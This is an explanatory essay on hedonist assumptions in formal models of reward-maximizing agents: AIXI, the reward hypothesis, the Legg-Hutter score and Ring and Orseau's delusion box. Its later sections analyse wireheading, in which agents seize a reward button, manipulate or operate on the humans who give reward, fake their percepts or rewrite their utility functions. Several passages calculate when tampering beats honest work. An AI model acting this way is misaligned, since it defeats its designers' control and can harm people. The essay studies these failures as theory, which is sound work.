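# Hedonist assumptions in formal models of reward-maximizing agents

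## What reward-maximizing agents are, and why they are called hedonist

A reward-maximizing agent is an idealized decision-maker whose only goal is to maximize the total of a number, called the reward signal, that it receives as part of its input. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical feedback. Theorists have also used it to define a perfectly intelligent agent. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which no computer could run exactly.

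Several theorists have argued from such models that a capable enough agent would gain reward by acting on the mechanism that delivers it, and would neglect the work its designers meant the reward to encourage. This behavior is usually called wireheading. Whether the conclusion holds for advanced agents in general, or only for agents defined in a particular way, depends largely on the modelling choice to make the reward signal itself the agent's final goal. This choice, here called the reward stipulation, makes the agent resemble the pleasure-seeker in an old theory of human motivation, which is why such agents are called "hedonist".

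### The loop of action and percept

Nearly all of these models share a framework that *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out in a standard form. At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite list, and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent receives at that step. In reinforcement learning, a percept consists of an observation and a reward. A chess program might observe the position on the board and receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a hypothetical humanoid robot whose observations are camera images and sounds, and whose reward combines its battery level and bodily condition with praise or punishment from a teacher.

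The history is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given step. A policy is a rule that takes any possible history and returns the next action. The theory treats the policy as the agent. The agent also needs a belief, which gives a probability to each percept that might come next, and a utility function, which assigns a value to histories or to states of the world. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward in it.

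Since a life may have no fixed end, most models discount later steps by multiplying the value of a step by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. This keeps infinite sums finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The expected value of a policy is the average of these discounted totals over all the futures that might follow, weighted by probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value.

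### AIXI in one line

The frame leaves open where the agent's beliefs come from. Hutter's answer was to let the agent consider every environment that a computer program could produce, and to trust short programs more than long ones. In its simplest version, with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps in place of discounting, AIXI chooses its action at step *k* as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

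The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. Given *q* and a sequence of actions, it returns the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum runs over the programs whose output matches a given sequence of percepts, including all those AIXI has already received. Any program whose output has differed from what AIXI received is therefore permanently excluded. Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.

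The expression in square brackets is the agent's only goal, the total reward from the present step to the last one. To its left, maxes and sums alternate because the agent alternates between choosing an action and receiving a percept. Each sum averages over the possible percepts at a step, while each max picks the best action given the percepts received by then. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

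Suppose AIXI has only two candidate programs, each describing a possible environment. The first is 3 bits long, and in its environment action A gives a reward of 1. The second is 5 bits long, and in its environment A gives 0. Action B gives 0.5 in both. The raw weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. With one step left, A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and B has 0.5, so AIXI picks A. If there were more steps and A returned 0, the 3-bit program would be ruled out, the 5-bit program would have all the weight, and AIXI would pick B from then on.

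If the lengths are swapped, the environment in which A pays has a weight of only 0.2. With one step left, B is the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.2 for A. With five steps left, it is better to open with A. There is a 0.2 probability that A pays every time, for a total of 5, and a 0.8 probability that AIXI gets nothing in the first round and switches to B for the other four, for a total of 2. That averages 2.6, and no plan that opens with B averages more than 2.5. The formula contains no bonus for curiosity, so trying A is worthwhile only because of the reward it may lead to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes AIXI's exploration the same way and adds that it stops once further knowledge has no expected use.

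The same report describes AIXI as optimal on average. It earns the most reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, but not necessarily the most in each one. AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can carry out its calculation exactly, and the known approximations are either far weaker or impractical. It is therefore a theoretical limit, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between it and the AI systems in use.

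The bracketed sum of rewards in AIXI's formula matters more here than AIXI's optimality. Two programs of equal length might send the agent a 1 for different events, one whenever the agent delivers checkmate and the other whenever it bridges two contacts on a circuit board. The formula has no term for chess and treats the two programs alike, since a program affects the choice only through its length and the percepts it yields. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that AIXI as it stands models only agents that "maximize an external reward signal", and they extend it to other goals. Many in reinforcement learning have thought this restriction harmless because of the reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximize.

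### The likeness to psychological hedonism

The language of pleasure entered reinforcement learning early. In the 1970s, the physiologist A. Harry Klopf proposed that individual neurons are hedonists, each working to increase a local analogue of pleasure and reduce a local analogue of pain. A project to assess his idea helped found modern reinforcement learning. One review of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits Selfridge, another early researcher, with the word "hedony" for the reward signal.

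Philosophers use the word "hedonism" for several theses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* distinguishes ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure has value, from psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain motivate us. The psychological thesis is the relevant one here. In its standard form, it holds that a person's only ultimate desire is for their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, calls a desire instrumental if a person has it only because they believe that satisfying it will help to satisfy another desire, and ultimate otherwise. A hedonist in this sense can want money, health, or a friend's recovery, but only because they believe these things will bring pleasure.

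Garson contrasts this with a weaker view, reinforcement hedonism, in which people may have ultimate desires for all sorts of things and pleasure merely sustains those desires. A mother could then care about her child for the child's own sake, although she would stop caring if doing so never brought her pleasure. AIXI matches the standard form because reward is the quantity it computes and maximizes, and everything else is only a means to reward. It has no separate goals for reward to strengthen or weaken.

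AIXI resembles a hedonist in that both ultimately desire a state of themselves rather than a state of the world. For AIXI, "desire" means only what its formula ranks options by. The hedonist wants money for the pleasure it brings, and AIXI plays a winning move for the reward of 1 that follows. If the hedonist got the same pleasure without the money, or AIXI got the same 1 without the win, neither would lose anything by its own standard. Although the reward comes from the environment in Hutter's model, it counts only as a number the agent receives, and outside events count only insofar as they change those numbers.

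The comparison to hedonists leaves out a good deal, starting with feeling. A reward is a number in a formula, while pleasure is a mental state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as uncontroversial that only subjects capable of mental life have it. Hutter doubts that anyone can say anything rigorous about AIXI's consciousness and leaves the question to philosophers of mind.

Even writers who look for something like happiness in these agents disagree about what it corresponds to. Daswani and Leike's *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) equates it with the temporal difference error, roughly the difference between how well things are going and how well the agent expected them to go. On that definition, an agent that received the highest possible reward at every step, and had learned to expect it, would have a happiness of zero. Tomasik's *Do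 Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) instead ties pleasure to the reward itself. Dopamine behaves much like a prediction error, and once an animal has learned that a cue predicts a treat, its dopamine spikes at the cue. Yet people know from their own experience that the main pleasure comes from consuming the treat. The mathematics of reward maximization cannot settle the dispute, because it works equally well if either view is right or if neither is.

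The comparison also implies nothing about real people. Psychological hedonism is a contested empirical thesis. Joseph Butler objected in 1729 that people desire esteem and knowledge, which are not pleasure, and David Hume added the examples of hunger, vengeance and the wish for another's happiness. These examples may well refute hedonism as an account of human beings, but they cannot count against the claim that AIXI maximizes reward, because Hutter defined it to do so. It remains an open question whether any agent that people build, or would have reason to build, fits that definition.

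Some comparisons use the ethical sense of "hedonist" instead. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares reinforcement learners to hedonistic act utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for everyone. Both add up a single quantity and choose the act with the highest total. But AIXI adds up only its own reward, and its formula ranks actions without implying that any of them is morally right.

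### Two assumptions under one label

Calling an agent hedonist can mean that its utility depends only on its inputs, or that it scores each future step by whatever standard it will have at that step. An agent can fit either description without the other, and much of the disagreement over reward-seeking agents comes from confusing the two.

According to the entry *delusion box* on LessWrong, a discussion site, what happens in the world affects a reinforcement learner's utility only if it affects the learner's input. The reward stipulation guarantees this, but an agent can have an input-based utility function without any reward. For example, its goal might be to see a certain picture on its camera or to predict its next observation correctly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) found that a delusion box, an imagined device for rewriting one's own inputs,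 undermines three of the four kinds of agent they studied, only one of which is a reinforcement learner.

A utility function defined on histories need not be input-based, because a history also records the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues see this as the main advantage of general utility functions, since a designer can make the goal depend on the agent's actions and so withhold credit for reward obtained by manipulation. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* goes further by having the agent infer a model of its environment from the history and compute utility from that model.

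The assumption about future standards arises only for agents that can change themselves. An agent that can rewrite its own utility function has some function $u_t$ at time *t*. To compare plans, it has to score the histories each plan might lead to, using either its present function $u_t$ or the function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues call an agent of the second kind hedonistic, because it aims to rate its situation highly at every future step, by the utility function it has at that step. The nearest human parallel is a person who would gladly take a drug that left them content with anything, and who counts that later contentment as a success now.

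Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. If it types a certain command instead of a move, it replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent, in this technical sense, types the command. An agent that judges the future by its present utility function does not, because its later self would no longer try to win and so would score badly by that function. The two assumptions are separate, however. A footnote explains that the result does not stop the second agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports high reward for lost games. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term "wireheading" for this kind of interference with incoming evidence or reward, and do not count it as self-modification.

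These assumptions give four versions of the chess agent. The table lists what each version has reason to do if cheating is possible and takes less effort than playing good chess.

| | Scores the future by its present utility function | Scores the future by the utility function it will have then |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility depends only on inputs** | Fake the report of a win | Fake the report, or rewrite its utility function so that anything counts as a win |
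| **Utility depends on the game itself** | Win games | Rewrite its utility function so that anything counts as a win |

AIXI belongs in the top left cell. It adds up rewards by a fixed rule, and its actions can affect the environment but not that rule. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the environment, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. It is a hedonist about its inputs, and the model has no way to represent it adopting a different standard later.

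## The case for defining an agent's goal as its reward

Hutter had a practical reason for giving AIXI this goal. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he argued that most if not all facets of intelligence amount to maximizing some utility function, but that outside special cases nobody knows in advance which utility function to write down or what environment the agent will face. A general theory therefore has to handle both an unknown environment and an unknown goal. AIXI uses its weighted programs to handle the environment and reward to handle the goal. Designers need not build the task into the agent if it receives a number that measures how well it is doing.

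Hutter's 2000 paper, which calls reward "credit", begins with agent and environment as two machines that read each other's output. This setup is symmetrical until Hutter separates part of the agent's input as credit and makes it the agent's goal to collect as much credit as possible. The credit is meant to let people control the agent. Hutter explains that humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

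### What a single number makes possible

Much of the paper shows how familiar problems can be stated as reward maximization. Over a long run, a chess agent rewarded only for winning will try to win as many games as it can in as little time as possible, though nobody has taught it any strategy. Hutter treats predicting sequences and cutting production costs the same way, and he includes painting nice pictures, with a human as judge. Reward seems especially suitable for painting, because a person who can't define a good painting can still tell whether she likes one.

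A reward signal can teach an agent a good deal even if it carries little information. Hutter recommends starting with simple tasks and rewarding about half of the agent's outputs, so that each reward carries as much information as possible. A yes-or-no signal carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if the answer is "yes" 99% of the time. In 2012, Hutter added that even crude teachers are good enough, provided their rewards tend to favor the right behavior.

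Reward also gives "the best agent" an exact meaning. AIXI is optimal on average, and Hutter reports a proof that it is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He admits that some of the available notions of optimality are weaker than he would like. Still, any comparison of agents across environments needs a scale that applies to both chess and driving, and reward provides one. Defining the goal as reward also makes the theory complete. Once the theorist has fixed the possible actions and percepts, the universal computer and the agent's lifetime, the formula determines every action without a separately specified utility function.

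*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) presents the case from the designer's side. People want a system that can solve any solvable task and that they can direct toward a particular one. Reinforcement learning offers both if designers construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, find an algorithm that maximizes expected reward, and ensure that solving the intended task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. An agent interested only in reward will then work on whatever task its designers reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), writing about preventing wireheading, still considered reinforcement learning the most promising framework for controlling generally intelligent agents.

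### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

All of this assumes that a designer can express what she wants as a reward. This assumption is known as the reward hypothesis. In its usual wording, which Sutton gave in 2004, everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization of" the expected total of a received number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

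"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. Its main theorem states that a reward function can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. The first four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the fifth is new.

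| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | One that treats justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | One that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, other things equal | One with a limit on average energy use |
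| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | One that puts any gain in safety above every gain in speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the gap between them but never reverse it | One that favors variety, so that the best next meal depends on the last |

If a ranking passes all five tests, its utilities satisfy

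$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here *t* is a single step (an observation and an action), *h* is the history that follows it, *r*(*t*) is the reward for that step, and γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, is the discount on everything afterward. The first four axioms alone guarantee a kind of reward, which is the amount by which each new step raises the utility of the whole history. But computing that amount may require remembering the entire past. The fifth axiom ensures that the latest step is enough to compute the reward.

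An ordinary goal can easily violate the independence axiom. Suppose a designer wants the fastest possible taxi service that uses no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A takes 30 minutes and 10 units. Route B takes 20 minutes and 12 units, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip on each trip decides between the chosen route and route C, which takes 40 minutes and 4 units. Mixing A with C averages 35 minutes and 7 units, while mixing B with C averages 30 minutes and 8 units. Both mixtures respect the limit and the one with B is faster, so the ranking has flipped, which the axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints of this kind can also violate continuity.

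Variety is a milder problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward function that depends only on the latest step. It also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether such a function exists for a given task and construct it if it does. One task that has no such function is to act differently in two situations, when it doesn't matter which action goes with which situation. A longer memory solves the problem. If the current state includes the previous meal, for example, a reward for eating fish after meat is easy to write.

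In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes down a reward function forces her goal to obey the five axioms, and they doubt that this is always appropriate. David Abel also co-wrote the paper that established the axioms. Completeness requires her to compare any two outcomes, but a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk that many people have, such as giving up a lot to make a good outcome certain but little for the same increase in probability when the outcome would still be unlikely. They concede that "dogma" is too harsh a word for the reward hypothesis, which its author presented as a hypothesis and which led to much of the field's best work. They recommend knowing what a reward function leaves out and staying open to other ways of stating goals, including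 constraints and logical formulas.

A defender can reasonably reply that completeness allows indifference, and that an agent that must act at every step will end up doing one thing or the other anyway. This does not fully meet the objection, because indifference and incomparability behave differently. If a person is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, they will choose the breakfast once it is made slightly better, but if the two are incomparable, they may not. On risk, Bowling and colleagues trace one troublesome example to the fifth axiom and repair it with extra memory. They also respond to psychologists' evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing how people pursue a goal from what the goal is. On balance, the hypothesis holds for a very wide range of tasks that a designer might set, with exceptions that are now fairly well understood.

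However, this dispute has little bearing on wireheading. An agent could have five reward channels, weigh them in a way that no single number can represent, and still care only about the rewards it receives through them.

### From a representation to a goal

The reward hypothesis is a claim about how to describe goals, while the reward stipulation specifies what an agent's goal is. The two are easy to confuse. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Sutton's hypothesis, assumes it for its purposes, and then defines the agent's goal as maximizing long-term reward. Its running example is a hiker looking for a stream, with a reward that rises as the hiker gets closer to the water. This reward works as a description of the hiker's goal because it ranks routes as a thirsty hiker would. But the hiker wants water, so she would have no reason to use a way of raising the reward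 while standing still.

Economists make the same distinction when they describe a shopper as maximizing a utility function without implying that the shopper wants utility itself. The distinction is missing from a familiar argument for psychological hedonism, which holds that because people usually feel pleasure when they get what they want, pleasure must be what they wanted.

The gap is visible in the mathematics too. Bowling and colleagues count the hypothesis as true if ranking policies by total reward gives the same order as ranking them by the goal. They also treat the case in which the goal belongs to a designer and the agent is a separate learner. The reward for each step is then, by definition, a function of what the designer observes. Suppose she watches ten games of chess. An honest program wins six. Another program loses all ten but has found a way to send itself a 1 after every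 game. The designer's reward function gives the honest program 6 and the cheat 0, and the theorem is about these totals. The numbers that actually arrive add up to 6 and 10, and these are the totals AIXI's formula maximizes. As long as the channel is faithful the two counts agree, and nobody needs to choose between them. (The designer's own observations can be wrong as well, but that is a different failure.)

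So the reward hypothesis does not entail that an agent's goal is its reward. Bowling and colleagues write that a system that could achieve everything people mean by goals would have to maximize reward "at least implicitly". A system can do that without having reward as its goal, just as a falling stone minimizes its potential energy without having that as a goal.

Hutter's practical point does support the step. A designer often cannot write her goal into the agent, so she has to send it information as reward while it runs, and the simplest rule for using that reward is to maximize it. Reward then serves both as information about what the designer wants and as the thing the agent wants. Nearly all the advantages in Hutter's case come from the first role, as his advice about getting the most information out of each reward shows. Making reward the agent's goal is an extra decision, which is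 convenient because the theorist doesn't have to say how an agent should interpret the information.

### Where the models write the stipulation in

The decision to define an agent's goal as its reward enters the formalism in three places. One is the percept, which includes the reward. This alone commits the agent to very little, because it could treat the reward purely as information about its task.

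AIXI's objective, the bracketed sum of rewards in its formula, defines the agent's goal as reward. Hutter (2003) writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, "The goal of the agent should be to maximize received rewards". The objective counts only those rewards, regardless of what they were supposed to measure.

The third place is the definition of intelligence. In 2000 Hutter already found it natural to call the system that collects the most credit "the best or most intelligent one". In 2007 he and Shane Legg turned the idea into a measure, now known as the Legg-Hutter score:

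$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. *V* is the expected total reward of policy π in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so simpler environments count for more. By construction, AIXI has the highest possible score.

Hutter quotes an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments, and the score is meant to capture it. But the score measures how much reward an agent collects, which depends on the agent's goals as well as its abilities. Any environment has a mirror image, which gives a reward of 1 − *V* for behavior that gets *V* in the original. An agent that ignores reward behaves identically in both, so if it collects 0.9 in one, it collects 0.1 in the other, and its average is 0.5 however capable it is. (The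 mirror image takes a slightly longer program, so the weights do not cancel perfectly.) A capable reward-seeker could collect 0.9 in both. Similarly, putting a minus sign in front of the bracketed sum in AIXI's formula produces an agent that predicts and plans exactly as well as AIXI but gets the lowest possible score.

The score is a reasonable way to compare agents that do pursue reward, since a defender can fairly answer that every test assumes the test-taker is trying and that a general test needs some common measure. But this doesn't justify expecting every highly intelligent agent to pursue reward. The argument that advanced AI will tend toward maximizing reward, because AIXI is the limit of intelligence and AIXI maximizes reward, only restates an assumption built into the definition of intelligence. Wireheading also doesn't count as a failure under this score, because if an odd sequence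 of actions makes an environment give the maximum reward from then on, those rewards count in full.

The formalism is still in use, including by its founders. Genewein and colleagues, whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, use the Legg-Hutter score as a formal basis for their notions of human-level AI and superintelligence, with AIXI as the endpoint of the scale. They add that they do not mean the score literally and that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI development. They again give reward two roles, as a signal that gives the agent partial information about its task and as the quantity AIXI maximizes. They list several shortcomings of the theory, including its uncomputability and its averaging over worlds unlike ours, but do not list the choice of reward as the goal.

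### Hutter on agents that control their reward

The designer's argument works only if solving the task brings the agent more reward than anything else it can do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates how this condition could fail. In its example, AIXI's programmers press a button to give it reward whenever it does something they like. They hope it will use its intelligence to work out what they want, but it would get more reward by taking control of the button.

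According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI already discusses the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might manipulate or threaten those humans to get more. Hibbard's own example is an agent that earns reward by helping a person and then performs brain surgery on her so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. Hutter regarded manipulation as a general problem with any intelligence greater than ours. The ability to manipulate people is a general problem of this kind, but the motive to do it for reward comes from the stipulation that the agent's goal is its reward.

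Hutter was less worried about an agent that tampers with the reward signal directly. In his 2012 list of social questions about AIXI, he treats this as the question of whether AIXI would take drugs. He answers "likely no", because an agent that hacked its reward system would probably die and so collect little reward in the long run. Most people avoid hard drugs for much the same reason.

Whether Hutter is right depends on how long the agent survives after tampering. Suppose an honest robot would receive 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps, a total of 500. If tampering gives it 1 per step but it neglects its battery and stops after 100 steps, it gets only 100, and Hutter is right. If it tampers and keeps itself charged for all 1,000 steps, it gets 1,000. Tampering is the better plan if the robot survives more than 500 steps. A drug user cannot easily separate the pleasure from the damage, but an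 agent that plans over its whole lifetime would look for a way to tamper without harming itself, since it must keep running to keep receiving reward. Hutter's reassurance therefore works best for agents that are bad at looking after themselves, which AIXI was not supposed to be. He seems to have had doubts, because the same entry refers readers to Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box.

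## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite their own inputs

Hutter expected reward to give people control over an agent. In January 2005, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that this would fail with AIXI, because AIXI could find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. AlexMennen (2013), who wrote the first version of LessWrong's entry on the delusion box, traces the argument to a message on SL4, a mailing list about future technology.

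This informal argument about a single agent leaves open how sure the agent must be that it controls the channel before it tries to use that control, and whether an agent with some other goal would behave differently. In 2011, Ring and Orseau published a similar argument that was precise enough to answer these questions.

### One agent with four possible goals

Ring and Orseau start from a general agent patterned on AIXI. It has a prior ρ over possible environments, a utility function *u* over histories, and a horizon function *w*, which sets how much each future step counts. They use "observation" for the whole percept and treat a reward, where there is one, as part of it. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, and two equations determine that value:

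$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)\qquad\qquad v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha)$$

The left-hand equation gives the value of an action, and the right-hand one gives the value of a history, which is its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. As in AIXI's formula, the calculation alternates between averaging over percepts and choosing the best action, here as far ahead as the horizon function allows. AIXI is the special case in which ρ favors short programs and *u* is the latest reward.

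This setup lets a theorist change an agent's goal without changing how it reasons. Ring and Orseau define four agents, which differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next *m* steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the percepts meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Every step, but each step of delay halves the value |
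| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior weight of all environments that fit the history | Only the step *m* steps ahead |

The knowledge-seeker's utility is the least familiar. If the environments that fit its history so far have a total weight of 0.4, its utility is −0.4. If the next percept rules out half of that weight, its utility rises to −0.2. The agent therefore prefers whatever will rule out the most weight.

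Each of the four agents also has an "optimal" version that knows the true environment from the start. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agents to behave like the optimal ones in the long run, and some of their statements cover only the optimal versions.

### What the box does

The delusion box stands between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. The inner environment sends out a percept, the box applies a function *d* to it, and the agent receives the result:

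$$o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the percept the inner environment sent and $o_t$ is the one that reaches the agent. The agent chooses *d*, since each of its actions combines a program for the box with an ordinary action in the world. Initially, the box passes every percept through unchanged.

When a chess agent loses a game, the inner environment sends the final position and a reward of 0. If the agent has programmed the box to leave the position alone and replace the reward with 1, the agent sees the lost position and receives a reward of 1.

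Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any control that a real agent has over its immediate surroundings, such as the ability to reprogram the hardware that issues its reward. To simplify, they assume that the inner environment has no access to the program in the box, so it cannot respond to the tampering. They also assume that the agent, which doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, has explored enough to give the box whatever probability their argument requires.

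### How sure the reward-seeker has to be

Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it would get per step without using the box. Ring and Orseau compare the two choices on terms that favor honesty. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists, and they count nothing at all if it doesn't. The value of using the box is therefore at least *p*. If the agent stays honest, it gets r̄ if the box exists, and they allow it the maximum of 1 if it doesn't. The value of honesty is then at most

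$$p\,\bar r+(1-p)=1-p(1-\bar r).$$

Using the box is better once *p* exceeds this number. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(2 − r̄) > 1, so the agent uses the box no later than when

$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step honestly will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. At 70%, using the box is worth at least 0.7, and staying honest is worth at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. For an agent that receives 0.9 honestly, the bound rises to 91%. An agent with a higher honest reward gains less from the box, so it needs to be surer that the box exists, but the bound stays below 100% unless the honest reward is already the maximum at every step.

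This threshold is an upper limit, and the agent may switch much sooner. If honest work also yields r̄ when there is no box, the threshold falls to r̄ itself, which is 50% in one example and 90% in the other. It falls much further if the agent can try the box for one step and go back to work if nothing happens. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and receives 0.9 per step for honest work, for a total of 900. A successful test yields 1,000, while a failed test loses one step's reward and leaves 899.1. Testing is then worthwhile if the probability of success is above about 0.9%. A high reward for honest work is therefore a weak safeguard, since over a long horizon even a gain of 0.1 per step justifies a test that risks only one step's reward.

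Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would also use the box. A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. This requirement doesn't stop the agent from using the box, because using the box increases its utility.

### Agents with no reward to fake

The goal-seeker receives no reward. Its designers give it a condition that its percepts must meet, such as seeing a certain picture on its camera. Suppose the shortest sequence of percepts that meets the condition is *n* steps long, and that reaching the goal by acting in the world takes *l* steps. Each step of delay halves the value, so faking the percepts is worth at least $p\cdot 2^{-n}$. Acting honestly is worth at most $2^{-l}$, whether or not there is a box. The agent uses the box no later than when

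$$p>2^{\,n-l}.$$

If three faked percepts are enough and the real task takes ten actions, the bound is $2^{-7}$, or 1/128. An agent that is 99% sure no box exists will still try to use one, because success in three steps is worth 128 times as much as success in ten.

That number depends heavily on the horizon function. Halving the value at every step makes the agent very impatient. If the value fell by 1% per step instead, saving seven steps would matter much less, and the same comparison would give a bound of 0.99⁷, about 93%. The goal-seeker's readiness to gamble on the box therefore comes mostly from its impatience. But if it is certain the box will work, it prefers the faked percepts at either discount rate whenever they save time.

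The prediction-seeker has a different reason to use the box. In a complicated world, it will make many wrong predictions before it learns how things work. A standard result limits the number of errors to about −log ρ(*q*), where *q* is the true environment. If there are only two possible percepts, the limit holds because the agent predicts the percept that carries more of the remaining weight. Each error then rules out at least half of that weight, which can happen only so many times before only the true environment remains. If the true environment takes a program of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 1,000 errors.

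Learning that a box exists should take the agent far fewer errors than learning the whole world, because all the environments with a box together have more weight than the true environment alone. If their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, the same formula gives only about 20 errors. Ring and Orseau conclude that once environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will program the box to output something perfectly predictable, such as an endless run of zeros. The agent then makes no more errors and learns nothing more about the world.

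Ring and Orseau compare the agents' use of the delusion box with human drug use and find that the reward-seeker is the least like an addict. It needs to overwrite only its reward, a single number, so it can go on reasoning and observing the world as before. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their percepts, so they can no longer observe the world.

### Why the knowledge-seeker mostly leaves the box alone

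The optimal knowledge-seeker gains little from percepts it wrote itself. Its program for the box is part of its action, and actions are part of the history, so every environment with a working box predicts the same faked percept. Receiving that percept can rule out environments without a box but cannot distinguish between those that have one. To rule out more environments, the agent has to see what the inner environment is sending. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently, though it may use it occasionally. They expect the learning version to behave the same way but do not prove it.

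Their knowledge-seeker also has a weakness. It looks for improbable histories, which helps it learn only if improbable percepts carry information. Such percepts are informative in their model because every candidate environment is a deterministic program. In a world with real randomness, a screen of static also produces an improbable history, but the agent learns nothing from it.

Aslanides (2016) shows this in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis that Hutter co-supervised, using software that runs small versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. He put agents in a 10 × 10 maze where a tile next to the starting point gave off random percepts. Two knowledge-seeking agents that look for improbable percepts stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third, designed to seek changes in its own beliefs, ignored the tile and explored normally. It also explored more than the other two in a maze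 without the noisy tile. With a separate belief about each tile, it visited about 99% of the reachable tiles in 200 steps on average, against 87% and 73% for the others. If a delusion box could generate random numbers, an agent that seeks improbable percepts would presumably find it as attractive as the noisy tile.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that such an agent's utility function is very specialized, and that people need a way to avoid self-delusion in agents built for many different purposes. This objection seems right, because an agent designed only to gain knowledge will not drive a taxi unless driving happens to be informative. The design that keeps it from deluding itself also makes it less useful for other tasks.

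### Agents that can lose their code

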